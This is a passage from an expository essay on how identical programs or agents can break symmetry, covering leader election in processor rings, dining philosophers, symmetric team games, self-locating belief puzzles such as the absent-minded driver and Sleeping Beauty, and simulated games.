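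For example, four processors might form a ring in which each has a lamp and can tell clockwise from counterclockwise. If the lamps alternate between on and off, processors on opposite sides of the ring have the same view. A program can tell the two with lit lamps from the two without, but it cannot tell the members of either pair apart. If only one lamp is on, each processor is a different number of clockwise steps from it, so all four views differ.

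Angluin used a ring of four processors. According to Itai and Rodeh's summary in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, opposite processors are always in the same state, so if one decides it is the leader, the one across the ring does too. She also showed, more generally, that no deterministic program can elect a leader in a network that "covers" a smaller one. For example, a ring of six processors named a, b, c, a, b, c covers a ring of three named a, b, c, because the larger ring looks the same from each of its positions as the smaller one does from the position with the same name.

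*Symmetric Synthesis* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2017) turns this reasoning into an algorithm that determines whether identical processes can meet a given specification. The algorithm relies on the principle that every asymmetry in the outputs must come from an earlier asymmetry in the inputs. The paper considers systems, such as traffic light controllers, in which every process sees all the inputs but starts reading the list of inputs at a different place. If all the processes started at the same place, they would always produce the same output.

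A different starting place would also help a version of S that can read the world program's source code. If each run received a copy that listed its own room first, S could tell from the altered line 5 what a press there would do, and press only in the east.

### Five philosophers and five forks

The dining philosophers need to behave differently from one another only temporarily, because everyone should get a turn to eat. Gurevich's philosophers raise both forks in a single move. In another possible version, they instead pick up one fork at a time, have no numbers and all move together.

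At every step, all five philosophers reach for the left fork, all five reach for the right fork, or none reaches for a fork. Each fork is on the left of only one philosopher and on the right of only one, so no two reach for the same fork at the same step. Either all five get the fork they want or none does. If one philosopher ever held the two forks needed to eat, all five would, and that would take ten forks. There are only five, so nobody ever eats.

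The two obvious programs both fail. If each philosopher takes the left fork and waits for the right one, each holds one fork forever. If each puts the left fork back whenever the right one is taken, they all put their forks back at the same time and start again. Ehlers and Finkbeiner cite this as a problem where only breaking the symmetry can avoid starvation.

One way to do so is to number the philosophers and have only number 0 start with the right fork. That philosopher and a neighbour then reach for the same fork, and only one of them can take it. This leaves one of the five forks free after the first step, so a philosopher who already holds a fork can pick it up and eat. The philosophers can also do without numbers if each tosses a coin before every attempt to decide which fork to take first, and puts that fork back if the other is not free. If the tosses are independent, their choices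 will almost certainly differ eventually.

### Names that can and cannot be compared

Unique numbers also let processors elect a leader. In the simplest method, each processor sends its number clockwise. A processor passes on any number larger than its own and all others it has seen, and discards smaller ones. A processor that receives its own number back becomes the leader.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 7 and 5 in clockwise order. Processor 7 discards both the 2 sent by processor 2 and the 5 that processor 2 passes on. The 7 travels past processors 5 and 2 and returns to processor 7, which becomes the leader. All three processors follow the same instructions but have different inputs.

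This method works because 7 is greater than 5. Gurevich's Self, by contrast, is only a pointer that each agent interprets as itself. To see whether such a pointer would be enough, suppose the east and west runs of S have private tokens, and S can only send tokens and check whether two are the same. Each run can then tell its own token from the other run's.

The states of the two runs are no longer identical, but swapping the tokens turns each into the other. The induction from the ring still works, because runs that match in this weaker sense send and receive matching messages and end up in matching states. If the east run concludes "I am the leader", the west run concludes the same about itself. If the east run proposes the west run as leader, the west run proposes the east run.

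A bare self-pointer is therefore enough to give identical copies conflicting goals, but not to make them choose different roles. Gurevich's philosophers have more than a bare pointer if their program can recognise the number 0 or compare two numbers. If it could only compute Me + 1, each philosopher would know which way the numbers run around the table, but the program could not single out one philosopher as the first.

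A self-pointer lets processors count themselves. A processor in a ring of unknown size can send its token around and count the links the token crosses before returning. Without tokens, the processors cannot reliably tell a ring of three from a ring of six, even if they toss coins. *Leader Election* explains that processors three places apart in the larger ring may happen to get the same tosses, and then each sees what it would see in the smaller ring.

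### Coins, seeds and messages

Itai and Rodeh give every processor its own random number generator and tell it the size of the ring. In each phase of their algorithm, each of the *a* active processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Every candidate then sends a message round the ring so that all the processors can count the candidates. If there is only one, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain active in the next phase. If there are none, the same processors try again.

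With two processors, the probability of exactly one candidate is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, so the election takes two phases on average. For very large rings, the average is about 2.44 phases. The algorithm is not guaranteed to finish within any fixed number of phases. Itai and Rodeh consider this unavoidable, since indistinguishable processors can break symmetry only if we accept a computation that might never end or a result that might be wrong.

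A commenter on *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* suggests a way for two copies that can communicate to take different roles. Each tosses a coin n times and sends the results to the other as an n-bit number. The copy with the smaller number takes the first role, and the other copy takes the second. They tie only if all n tosses match, which has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. With twenty tosses, that is less than one in a million.

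The coins must be independent. Programs often calculate "random" bits from a starting number, called a seed. Two copies with the same seed calculate the same bits, so they tie however large n is. In Itai and Rodeh's model, each processor has its own endless list of random numbers, and each step depends on the next number in the list. Independent random bits are therefore a kind of input that can differ between copies, and two runs that have read different bits are no longer exact duplicates.

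In Dai's game, two copies get $10 each if one chooses A and the other B. Suppose the copies aren't given numbers. If S has no random bits, they make the same choice and get nothing. If each independently chooses A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most ½, when p = ½, so they can expect at most $5 each. Tossing more coins doesn't help unless the copies can compare the results. If they can, they can use any difference between their tosses to decide who chooses A. If the tosses are all the same, each copy can toss one more coin to choose its option, and they then fail half the time.

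| What the copies have | Probability that they differ | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| The same input and no random bits | 0 | $0 |
| Random bits from a shared seed | 0 | $0 |
| Independent fair coins, no messages | 1/2 | $5 |
| Ten independent tosses each, with messages | 2047/2048 | just under $10 |
| The numbers 1 and 2 | 1 | $10 |

Breaking the symmetry does not tell a copy where it is. Dai's game only requires the copies to act differently, but in the house with the altered line 5 it also matters which one presses. A press in the east earns one coin and a press in the west destroys three. Suppose the two runs use coin flips and messages to arrange that exactly one of them presses. That run is equally likely to be in the east or the west, so the average result is ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1 coin. They would do better if neither pressed.

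### Identical players with one strategy

Game theorists study a similar restriction when they require several players to use the same strategy. The players may still act differently, because a strategy can include coin tosses or depend on what each player sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study shared strategies in teams whose players all receive the same payoff, partly because they expect many artificial agents to run the same source code (*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, 2022).

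The main example has two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of people, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both go to the same group. If each taxi drives to work with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p). The best shared strategy is for each taxi to toss its own fair coin, which yields 1.5 on average. The taxis could get 2 if they had a way to divide the trips.

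Neither taxi can do better by departing from the coin toss on its own. While one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other gets 1.5 on average whatever it does, so the shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in any such team, if no small change that all the interchangeable players make together would improve their shared strategy, then no player can gain by changing alone, even by a large amount.

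The proof starts by supposing that one player could gain by switching to some action. If every interchangeable player then moves a very small amount of probability to that action, it is far more likely that exactly one player's action changes than that several do. With two players and a shift of 0.01, for example, the probabilities are about 0.02 and 0.0001. Since a change by one player is an improvement on average, a small enough joint shift would also be an improvement, which contradicts the assumption that no small joint shift is.

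Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner had already pointed out in 1972 that when players have a common goal, their best combination of strategies is an equilibrium, even if it gives each player a different strategy. Slepnev's claim about such players relies on the same point. The newer theorem extends it to players who can't tell which of them should do what, so a run of S that regards itself as a separate player still has no reason to depart from the best shared strategy. Like Slepnev's claim, the theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma.

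An equilibrium can still be a bad shared strategy. Suppose each group of passengers is large enough to need two taxis, and the payoff is 1 if both taxis go to the same group and 0 otherwise. Tossing fair coins is again an equilibrium, but it yields only 0.5 on average, the worst result of any shared strategy. Two separate players could keep tossing coins, since neither gains by changing alone. Someone choosing a policy for both would send them to the same group.

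Copies sometimes do better if they don't try to divide the labour. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that get 1 if all of them play a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays b and the other nine play c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot plays b with probability 0.1 and c with probability 0.9, exactly one plays b only about 39 per cent of the time, so the best shared strategy is for everyone to play a.

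A shared strategy that relies on coins can also be unstable when several players can change at once. If one taxi starts driving to work with probability 0.6, the other gets 1.6 by always driving home and only 1.4 by always driving to work. It has a reason to stop tossing its coin, and the two can gradually move towards one driving to work and the other driving home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a shared optimum is stable under small joint changes only if it involves no randomness. They generated games with random payoffs for two to five players, and in 36 to 60 per cent of them, depending on the size of the game, the best shared strategy they found was unstable in this sense. Taxis that run the same program on the same input can't develop different strategies in this way until somebody modifies one of them or their experiences differ.

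### Two games that differ only in a label

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* presents the limits on copies' ability to act differently as a problem for superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's term for reasoning that assumes everyone who thinks as you do will make the same choice. In the penny correlation game, two players each choose heads or tails and get one point each if they match. Against an exact copy, you can pick heads for any silly reason and be certain of winning. In the anti-correlation game, you each get the point only if you differ. If you and your copy choose by flipping coins, you can expect half a point if the flips are independent, and nothing if your random number generators give the same results.

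In classical game theory these are the same game, because swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns matching choices into different ones. But superrational players win one version and do badly in the other. The poster thinks their reasoning is correct in both cases and that no theory of rationality can remove the difference. So we should not expect theories built on logical correlation to produce a tidier game theory than the classical one.

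One respondent argues that two games are equivalent only if the renaming preserves everything a player can reason about. Exact copies reason about which option is called heads, so the renaming changes their game. The poster objects that this approach could justify any claim. If someone said the right move in the prisoner's dilemma depended on sunspots, they could defend it by declaring that games with different sunspots are not equivalent.

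The objection is fair to a definition that stands alone, but there is a reason to treat the names as relevant here. The anti-correlation game looks like this as a world program:

```
1  first  = S()
2  second = S()
3  points = 2 if first and second differ, otherwise 0
```

To swap the labels for one player, we change line 2 to `second = opposite(S())`. S now wins whatever it returns, because the world program reverses one of the two outputs, but the runs of S have not changed. Classical game theory assumes that each player can take account of a change made for that player alone. Here the change is at the place where S is called, and S cannot use that place to give different answers. Sunspots make no comparable difference to what a program can do.

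Another commenter points out that players who can see their numbers could win the anti-correlation game. The poster agrees but replies that twins with visible numbers need not act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. Exact copies are guaranteed to make matching choices, which helps them cooperate but also prevents them from dividing roles.

The same commenter suggests that correlated equilibria may be a better model than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players base their choices on outside signals, as drivers do at a traffic light. One driver sees green and the other sees red, and neither gains by disobeying. For exact copies, the signals have to differ, because receiving the same signal would not help them choose different actions.

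Someone who works on distributed computing was not surprised that the two penny games have different results. That field treats agreement and symmetry breaking as separate problems, and a system that can solve one may be unable to solve the other. Two copies that cannot communicate agree automatically, but they can break symmetry only if something already distinguishes them. This explains the results better than calling them a failure of rationality, though it supports the poster's warning against expecting a tidy theory.

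### Processes, roles and agents

All these results are compatible with counting either one agent or two in the house. Someone who counts two can say that they get nothing in Dai's unnumbered game because neither can act differently from the other, while someone who counts one can say that it gives a single answer, which appears twice. They will agree on every payoff in the table above. Emmons and colleagues mention that the mathematics also allows both descriptions, since we can interpret a game with a single forgetful player as a game among several players who share a strategy.

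The proofs about rings take the number of processors as given, so they cannot settle the matter. Computer scientists sometimes also count roles. Michail and Spirakis, in *How Many Cooks Spoil the Soup?*, define a process's role at a given moment as the entire content of its memory, so two processes have the same role when their states are equal. If 7 processes are in one state, 12 in another and 52 in a third, there are 71 processes and three roles. In the original house there are two runs but only one role at each stage of the computation. Counting roles comes close to the narrower reading of van Merwijk's remark. The one-agent answer goes further, because it implies there is one agent even after the runs of S have diverged into different roles.

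Michail and Spirakis study how many processes can keep the same role while a system completes its task. A group can determine whether at least five of its members started with a 1 while keeping many processes in every role that is in use. To determine whether the number of 1s is odd, it must at some point reduce some role to a few processes, however large the group is. They regard this as a weakness because a task that depends on a single leader can fail if that process crashes, whereas several processes in the same role can cover for each other.

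An engineer who wants to know how many crashes a system can survive therefore counts two matching processes as two, even if their states never differ until one fails. Someone who gives the one-agent answer can accept this count and describe the crash as the loss of one of the places where the agent's decision takes effect.

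## Deciding without knowing which call you are

When both rooms have a lit lamp and a clock at 0, S can read the whole world program and still not know whether it is answering the call on line 2 or the one on line 4. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. Someone can have it even while knowing every fact about the world, as Lewis's two gods do.

If S chooses one policy for all its calls, it can ignore the uncertainty about which call it is, because it only needs to know how the policy affects the total. A run that regards itself as a separate agent has to consider which room it is in. With the altered line 5, its press adds one coin if it is in the east and costs three if it is in the west, whatever the other run does. If its credence (degree of belief) is ½ for each room, it expects a press to lose one coin on average, so it doesn't press, which is also the best policy. But if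 it is 80 per cent confident that it is in the east, it expects a press to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 coins on average. The other run is equally confident, so both press and the house loses two coins. A run that reasons this way therefore needs a good reason for dividing its credence evenly.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) offers such a reason. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences, including reading the message, and the Force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. If he reasoned that he is safe on the moon and can ignore the threat to Dup, Dup would reason the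 same way and be wrong. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender.

This follows from Elga's principle of indifference, which says that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. His centred worlds mark a time as well as an individual, and two of them are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals are in states that feel the same from the inside. The principle doesn't require you to take seriously the idea that nothing exists except your own deluded brain in a vat, since that would be a different world from the one you believe in. Elga contrasts this with Hartry Field's story of a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats and notices that their experiences come from a program about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. The man already believes that the brains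 exist, so he only has to ask which individual he is. If many of the brains are in his state of mind, he should be confident that he is one of them.

Elga argues for equal credence by adding a coin toss. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate both wake up whatever the result. Al's credence in heads should be 10 per cent, and it should stay the same if he learns that he is Al. Elga claims, controversially, that it should also stay the same if Al learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. If all this is right, it follows by algebra that Al's credence in being Al must be ½.

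To support the controversial claim, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, while the other remains in a coma. Al knew beforehand that whoever woke up would remember being Al, however the coin landed. Elga therefore thinks that waking up with those memories is no evidence about the coin, and that the credence in heads should still be 10 per cent.

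This argument's main weakness is that someone who doubts the principle has little reason to accept the last step. Suppose Al wakes up in the original story with a credence of 0.8 that he is Al. His credence is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 that he is Al and the coin landed heads, and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 that he is the duplicate and it landed tails. If he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads rises from 0.1 to 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.31. It stays at 0.1 only if he started with a credence of 0.5 that he is Al. The argument therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion, although some may find Elga's judgement about the coma more convincing than the principle.

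In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A fair coin toss involves risk, because we know the chances. Nobody tossed a coin to decide whether the reader of the message would be Dr. Evil or Dup, so he may have no grounds for assigning ½ or any other probability. Weatherson also argues that such principles tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical situations. An infinite universe is probably one such situation. If it contains infinitely many duplicates of Dr. Evil, equal credences in being each of them cannot add up to 1, because the sum is zero if each credence is zero and infinite if each is positive.

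Elga is uneasy about one consequence, that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. He would then be confident that he was one of these brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Someone who counts exact duplicates as one would avoid the race, because extra brains in the same state would not add to the number of people Dr. Evil might be.

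### The absent-minded driver

Credences are harder to assign when the number of runs depends on what the runs do. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who sits in a bar and plans his journey home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Written as a world program, his journey looks like this:

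```
1  if S() is "exit":        payoff = 0
2  else if S() is "exit":   payoff = 4
3  else:                    payoff = 1
```

The call on line 2 takes place only if the first call returns "continue". If S has no random bits, both calls return the same answer, so the driver never gets home. Exiting yields 0 and continuing yields 1, so he should plan to continue. He can do better by tossing a biased coin at each junction. If he continues with probability p, his expected payoff is:

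```
V(p) = (1 − p) × 0  +  p(1 − p) × 4  +  p² × 1  =  4p − 3p²
```

A fair coin gives him 5/4. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

His plan begins to look wrong when he reaches a junction. The driver without a coin intends to continue, which takes him past both junctions, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth only 1, so he wants to exit, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach a junction. But a driver who exits never gets to the second junction. If he takes this into account, he will conclude that he is at the first one and should continue after all, which returns him to his original plan and the same argument for exiting.

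The conflict remains if he has a coin. With p = 2/3, he reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so Piccione and Rubinstein set his credence in being at the first junction at 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he now reconsiders p for the rest of the journey:

```
0.6 × (4p − 3p²)  +  0.4 × (4 − 3p)
```

At the second junction, where he either exits for home or continues to the motel, his expected payoff is 4 − 3p. Schwarz (2008) calculates in *The Absentminded Driver* that keeping p at 2/3 now appears to be worth 8/5, while changing it to 1/3 appears to be worth 9/5. Yet a driver who used 1/3 at both junctions would get only 1 on average. Letting the credence vary with p does not solve the problem, because the best p is then about 0.53 rather than 2/3.

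Nine typical trips show where the extra value comes from. With p = 2/3, the driver takes the first exit on three of them, gets home on two and ends up at the motel on four. He earns 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12, or 4/3 per trip. But he visits fifteen junctions, nine first ones and six second ones. If we record the current trip's payoff at every junction, we count all 12 twice, because every trip with a nonzero payoff passes through both junctions. The average is then 24/15, or 8/5, which is correct as an average over junctions. But the driver receives his payoff once per trip, and a choice that raises the average over junctions can lower what he earns.

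### One driver or two agents

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They treat the driver as one decision-maker, but one who controls only his action at the junction where he is. He has to take his action at the other junction as given, even though he knows that the same reasoning will lead to the same action there. Let p be the probability of continuing here and q the probability of continuing at the other junction. At the first junction he can expect 4p − 3pq, and at the second 4 − 3p. He gets to the second junction q times as often as to the first, so his expected payoff is:

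```
(4p + 4q − 6pq) / (1 + q)
```

If q is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. He can use the same probability here without wanting to change it only when q is exactly 2/3. That is the probability he chose at the bar, so he has no reason to change his plan at the junction.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that we should describe decision problems so that a decision-maker never faces the same decision point twice on one path. In his version, the driver consists of two agents. Each is equally likely to act first and takes the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, they again continue with probability 2/3.

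The two treatments agree about the plan, but Gilboa's agents have an option that the driver lacks: one can always exit while the other always continues. Half the time the one who continues comes first and they get home, so their expected payoff is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point this out in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to papers responding to their earlier one. To use this equilibrium, each agent would have to know whether it is the one who exits, and S has no input that provides this information.

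They also doubt that anybody in the driver's position would think of himself as two independent selves, and they are not persuaded by Aumann and colleagues' claim that controlling the other junction from the current one would take magic. They ask why a driver who changes his mind now should not treat this as evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. If any change would also apply at later junctions, the only plan he would not want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. This plan is still a poor one when judged from the bar, where it is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19.

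Schwarz finds another problem with the test that Aumann and colleagues propose. If q is 2/3, every choice of p has the same expected payoff of 8/5, so the driver has no positive reason to choose 2/3. And if he has no coin, neither exiting nor continuing passes the test. Aumann and colleagues did not find the version without a coin particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein think it shows the paradox in its strongest form.

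Schwarz's own solution changes the credences. He gives each kind of trip the probability that the coin gives it, however many junctions the trip includes. When p is 2/3, the driver's credence that he is on a trip with two junctions is 2/3, which he divides equally between them. His credence that he is on a trip that ends at the first junction is 1/3, so his total credence in being at the first junction is 2/3. If he also assumes that he will use the same p at both junctions, his expected payoff is again 4p − 3p², so the advice never changes.

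Under this solution, if the driver learns that he is at the first junction, his credence that he will continue must become (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = ½. This is strange, because he is about to toss a coin that makes him continue with probability 2/3.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulated run

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot tell whether it is being simulated for the prediction or making the real choice. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already in the closed one. But if the agent is being simulated, its choice does affect whether the closed box is filled.

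Suppose the run's credence in being the simulated one is ½ and it wants the real run to get as much money as possible. If it is simulated, taking one box rather than two causes the real run to find an extra $1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. The expected causal gain is:

```
½ × 1,000,000  −  ½ × 1,000  =  $499,500
```

The gain is the same whatever the other run does, so the argument does not rely on any logical correlation between the two runs. It doesn't rely heavily on Elga's principle either, since any credence above 1 in 1,001 favours taking one box.

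The argument depends on the simulated run's goal. If each run's goal is only to maximise the money it receives itself, the million is worth nothing to the simulated run. Taking one box then has an expected gain of ½ × 0 − ½ × 1,000 = −$500. Both runs therefore take both boxes, and the real run finds the closed box empty and leaves with $1,000. A rule such as "maximise my money" could lead to either result, depending on whether "my" refers to this run alone or to a person who will receive the real run's winnings.

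The threat to Dr. Evil, by contrast, works only if he cares what happens to him even if he is Dup. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, 2024) point out that a threat of torture inside a simulation has no effect on an agent that cares only about the real world, even if the agent is itself in the simulation. If Dr. Evil cared only about destroying the Earth, he could agree that he was probably Dup and still refuse to surrender.

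In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extend the argument about Newcomb's problem. They look for self-locating beliefs that would lead causal decision theory to the policy an agent would have chosen in advance. In some of their models, the world runs simulations of the agent. Another approach extends the method that gave the driver a credence of 0.6, and does not need to assume such simulations. For each approach, they work out which policies causal decision theory permits, and prove that under certain conditions the best policy is one of them.

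The best equilibrium need not be the only one. In Slepnev's button game, a causal reasoner who expects the other player to press button 1 will press it too, so two runs that reason this way can each get $100 instead of $200.

### Choosing without a credence

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes a way to find the right choice without asking how likely you are to be each copy. "Anthropic" here means reasoning from one's own existence or position. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday without knowing what day it is. If a fair coin has landed heads, this is her only awakening. If it has landed tails, she takes a drug that makes her forget Monday and wakes again on Tuesday.

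"Halfers" say that her credence in tails when she wakes up should be 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" say it should be 2/3 (and 1/3 for heads), because two of her three possible awakenings follow tails. Schwarz gives the driver a halfer's credences, whereas the credence of 0.6 is a thirder's.

We can't settle this dispute by looking at what people choose. Armstrong notes that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory generally makes the same choices as a thirder who follows causal decision theory. In the driver's case, Schwarz reached 2/3 with a halfer's credences and the assumption that the choices at the two junctions change together, while Aumann and colleagues reached it with a thirder's credences and the assumption that the choice at the other junction is fixed.

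Armstrong instead uses the chances of the coin, Beauty's utility function and the fact that her copies will choose alike. Suppose that every time she wakes up, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the highest price x that she should pay? On Sunday, she can work out what she would want her later selves to do. If she cares only about a cause to which all the profits go, she notes that she will buy twice after tails and once after heads:

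```
½ × 2(1 − x)  +  ½ × (−x)  =  1 − 1.5x
```

The result is positive if x is below £2/3. Suppose instead that she counts her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average welfare. Her gain on tails then counts only once, and she expects ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she should pay no more than £½. Armstrong assumes she can commit on Sunday to the price she prefers, unless her later selves will forget the commitment or want something different.

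In another version, nobody exists on Sunday, before the coin toss. A machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, in identical rooms. Armstrong argues that how a decision problem arose should not matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same, so people who support the same cause should again pay up to £2/3.

Selfish copies are a harder case. The machine might create two people, Beauty and Snow White. After heads, it creates one of them, with equal probability, and after tails it creates both. If Beauty cares only about the particular person she is, the coupon is worth ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½(1 − x) to her, so she should pay up to £2/3. The middle term is zero because she does not mind if Snow White loses money in a world without Beauty. If she regards whoever exists after heads as herself, because that person would have the same mind, the zero becomes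 −x and her limit falls to £1/2.

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A common cause, or the total welfare of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| One particular person | £2/3 |
| One particular person after tails, and whoever exists after heads | £1/2 |

To derive the two selfish prices, Armstrong assumes that agents should choose alike whenever they face the same possible combinations of choices with the same utilities. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object, because the assumption lets each copy treat the other's choice as tied to its own. He also thinks selfishness is not a stable concept. His approach at least explains why neither price seems right for everyone, and it identifies something about Beauty that would make one of them right for her, although a critic might say that choosing a definition of selfishness is no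 easier than choosing between halfers and thirders.

Some halfers' probabilities depend on whom they count as an observer of the relevant kind. This approach has a similar oddity, because an agent's decisions change with the population it cares about. Suppose Beauty cares about the average welfare of her copies and eight other people. Two of the ten people gain after tails, and one of the nine loses after heads, so she should pay up to £9/14, or about 64 pence, instead of 50. If she cares about a very large population, her limit approaches £2/3. Armstrong sees a close analogy between the halfers' dependence on whom they count and this dependence on population, which is a known difficulty with average utilitarianism.

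Armstrong introduces "self-confirming linkings" for agents that are not identical. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will both do the same" is self-confirming because two players who believe it will both cooperate, while "we will do opposite things" is not, because two players who believe it will both defect. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises its expected utility. If the agents want different things, they also need a fair way to divide their gains, and Armstrong does not provide one.

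### Players who simulate their own game

The selfish runs of S that knew their rooms fought over the coins in the hall and ended up with 3 coins each instead of 5. Kovarik and colleagues show how uncertainty about being simulated could give such players a reason to share. They have AI agents in mind, since someone with an agent's source code can simulate it accurately, but their result applies to any players that a computer can reproduce.

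One simulation is not enough. Suppose a device shows the two real players a simulation of their game before they act. Once they have watched it, they know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do, so both grab. What happened in the simulation makes no difference. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated players watch a simulation too, and so on. To prevent an endless series, the device refuses each request with a small probability, such as 1 per cent. If p is the probability that it agrees, and E and W are the programs of the east and west players, the procedure is:

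```
1  play():
2    with probability p:  seen = play()
3    otherwise:           seen = nothing
4    return seen, followed by the choices E(seen) and W(seen)
```

The innermost players act first, without having seen anything. The players one level up see those actions and then act, and this continues up to the real players, who see every simulation before they choose. Kovarik and colleagues assume that players cannot distinguish a simulation from reality and that only the real choices affect the payoffs. A simulated east player therefore wants coins for the real east player.

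Suppose both players share as long as everyone they have seen has shared, and otherwise grab. A player who has seen only sharing can expect 5 coins by sharing too. With probability 1 − p, the player is real and would get 10 coins by grabbing. With probability p, the player is simulated, and grabbing would make everyone further up grab as well, so the real player would get 3. Grabbing is worth 10(1 − p) + 3p = 10 − 7p, which is less than 5 if p is above 5/7. If the device refuses 1 per cent of the time, p is 0.99 and grabbing is worth 3.07 coins.

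The main theorem is that such a game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with probability p of another round each time. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. In an ordinary repeated game, players reach round k + 1 with probability pᵏ. Multiplying all payoffs by 1 − p, which keeps them on the scale of a single game, gives that round weight pᵏ(1 − p). This is also the probability that exactly k simulations precede the real choice in the simulated version, so any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

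Results about repeated games therefore carry over. Under one of them, a folk theorem, players can sustain any achievable payoffs in equilibrium if p is high enough and each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. These equilibria include sharing, but also much less fair arrangements in which a player accepts exploitation at certain levels for fear of worse. Fighting at every level also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to use the device only if all of them expect to do better with it.

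The players can also reach these conclusions by reasoning from their own position, without settling the dispute between halfers and thirders. The driver could face the same choice twice on one journey, but a player in this game knows how many simulations lie below, and at most one pair of players sees any given number. Kovarik and colleagues call some methods of assigning credences regular, including thirding and one form of halfing. Under these methods, a player's credence in being n levels below reality is pⁿ(1 − p), which is also the probability of exactly n further rounds in a repeated game.

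The players cooperate because they may be in a simulation that someone is watching. They don't have to be copies, or treat their own choices as evidence of what the other will do, so the argument should also persuade people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But it requires simulations that the players cannot detect, and Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable agent might always be able to find an experiment that reveals whether it is in one.

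## How alike two programs must be to count as one

The device in the simulated game runs the players' own programs, E and W. A predictor might instead run a shorter or faster program that gives the same answers. Whether it is then still running the agent or running a different program depends on how alike two programs must be to count as one.

Four short programs illustrate the main options. Each takes a whole number of at least 1:

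```
P1(n):  total = 0
        for i from 1 to n:  total = total + i
        return total

P2(k):  sum = 0        # running total
        for j from 1 to k:  sum = sum + j
        return sum

P3(n):  return n × (n + 1) / 2

P4(n):  return 2 × n − 1
```

The texts of P1 and P2 differ only in the names they use and in a comment in P2, which the machine ignores. Both programs follow the same algorithm, adding up the numbers one at a time. P3 uses a formula instead, so its algorithm is different, but it computes the same function as P1. P4 computes a different function, since it returns 5 for the input 3, where the others return 6. All four programs agree for 1 and 2, so if the world program never passes any other number, nobody could tell them apart by their outputs.

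| Standard | P1 and P2 | P1 and P3 | P3 and P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | no | no | no |
| Same algorithm | yes | no | no |
| Same input-output function | yes | yes | no |
| Same outputs on the inputs that occur (1 and 2) | yes | yes | yes |

The algorithm standard is the hardest to make precise. If P1 instead added the numbers from n down to 1, people may disagree about whether it would be a different algorithm. Decision theorists often say "algorithm" when they need only the function. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek represents an agent's decision algorithm as a mathematical function and sets aside the finer notion on which different algorithms can give the same outputs for the same inputs.

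### What a program can check

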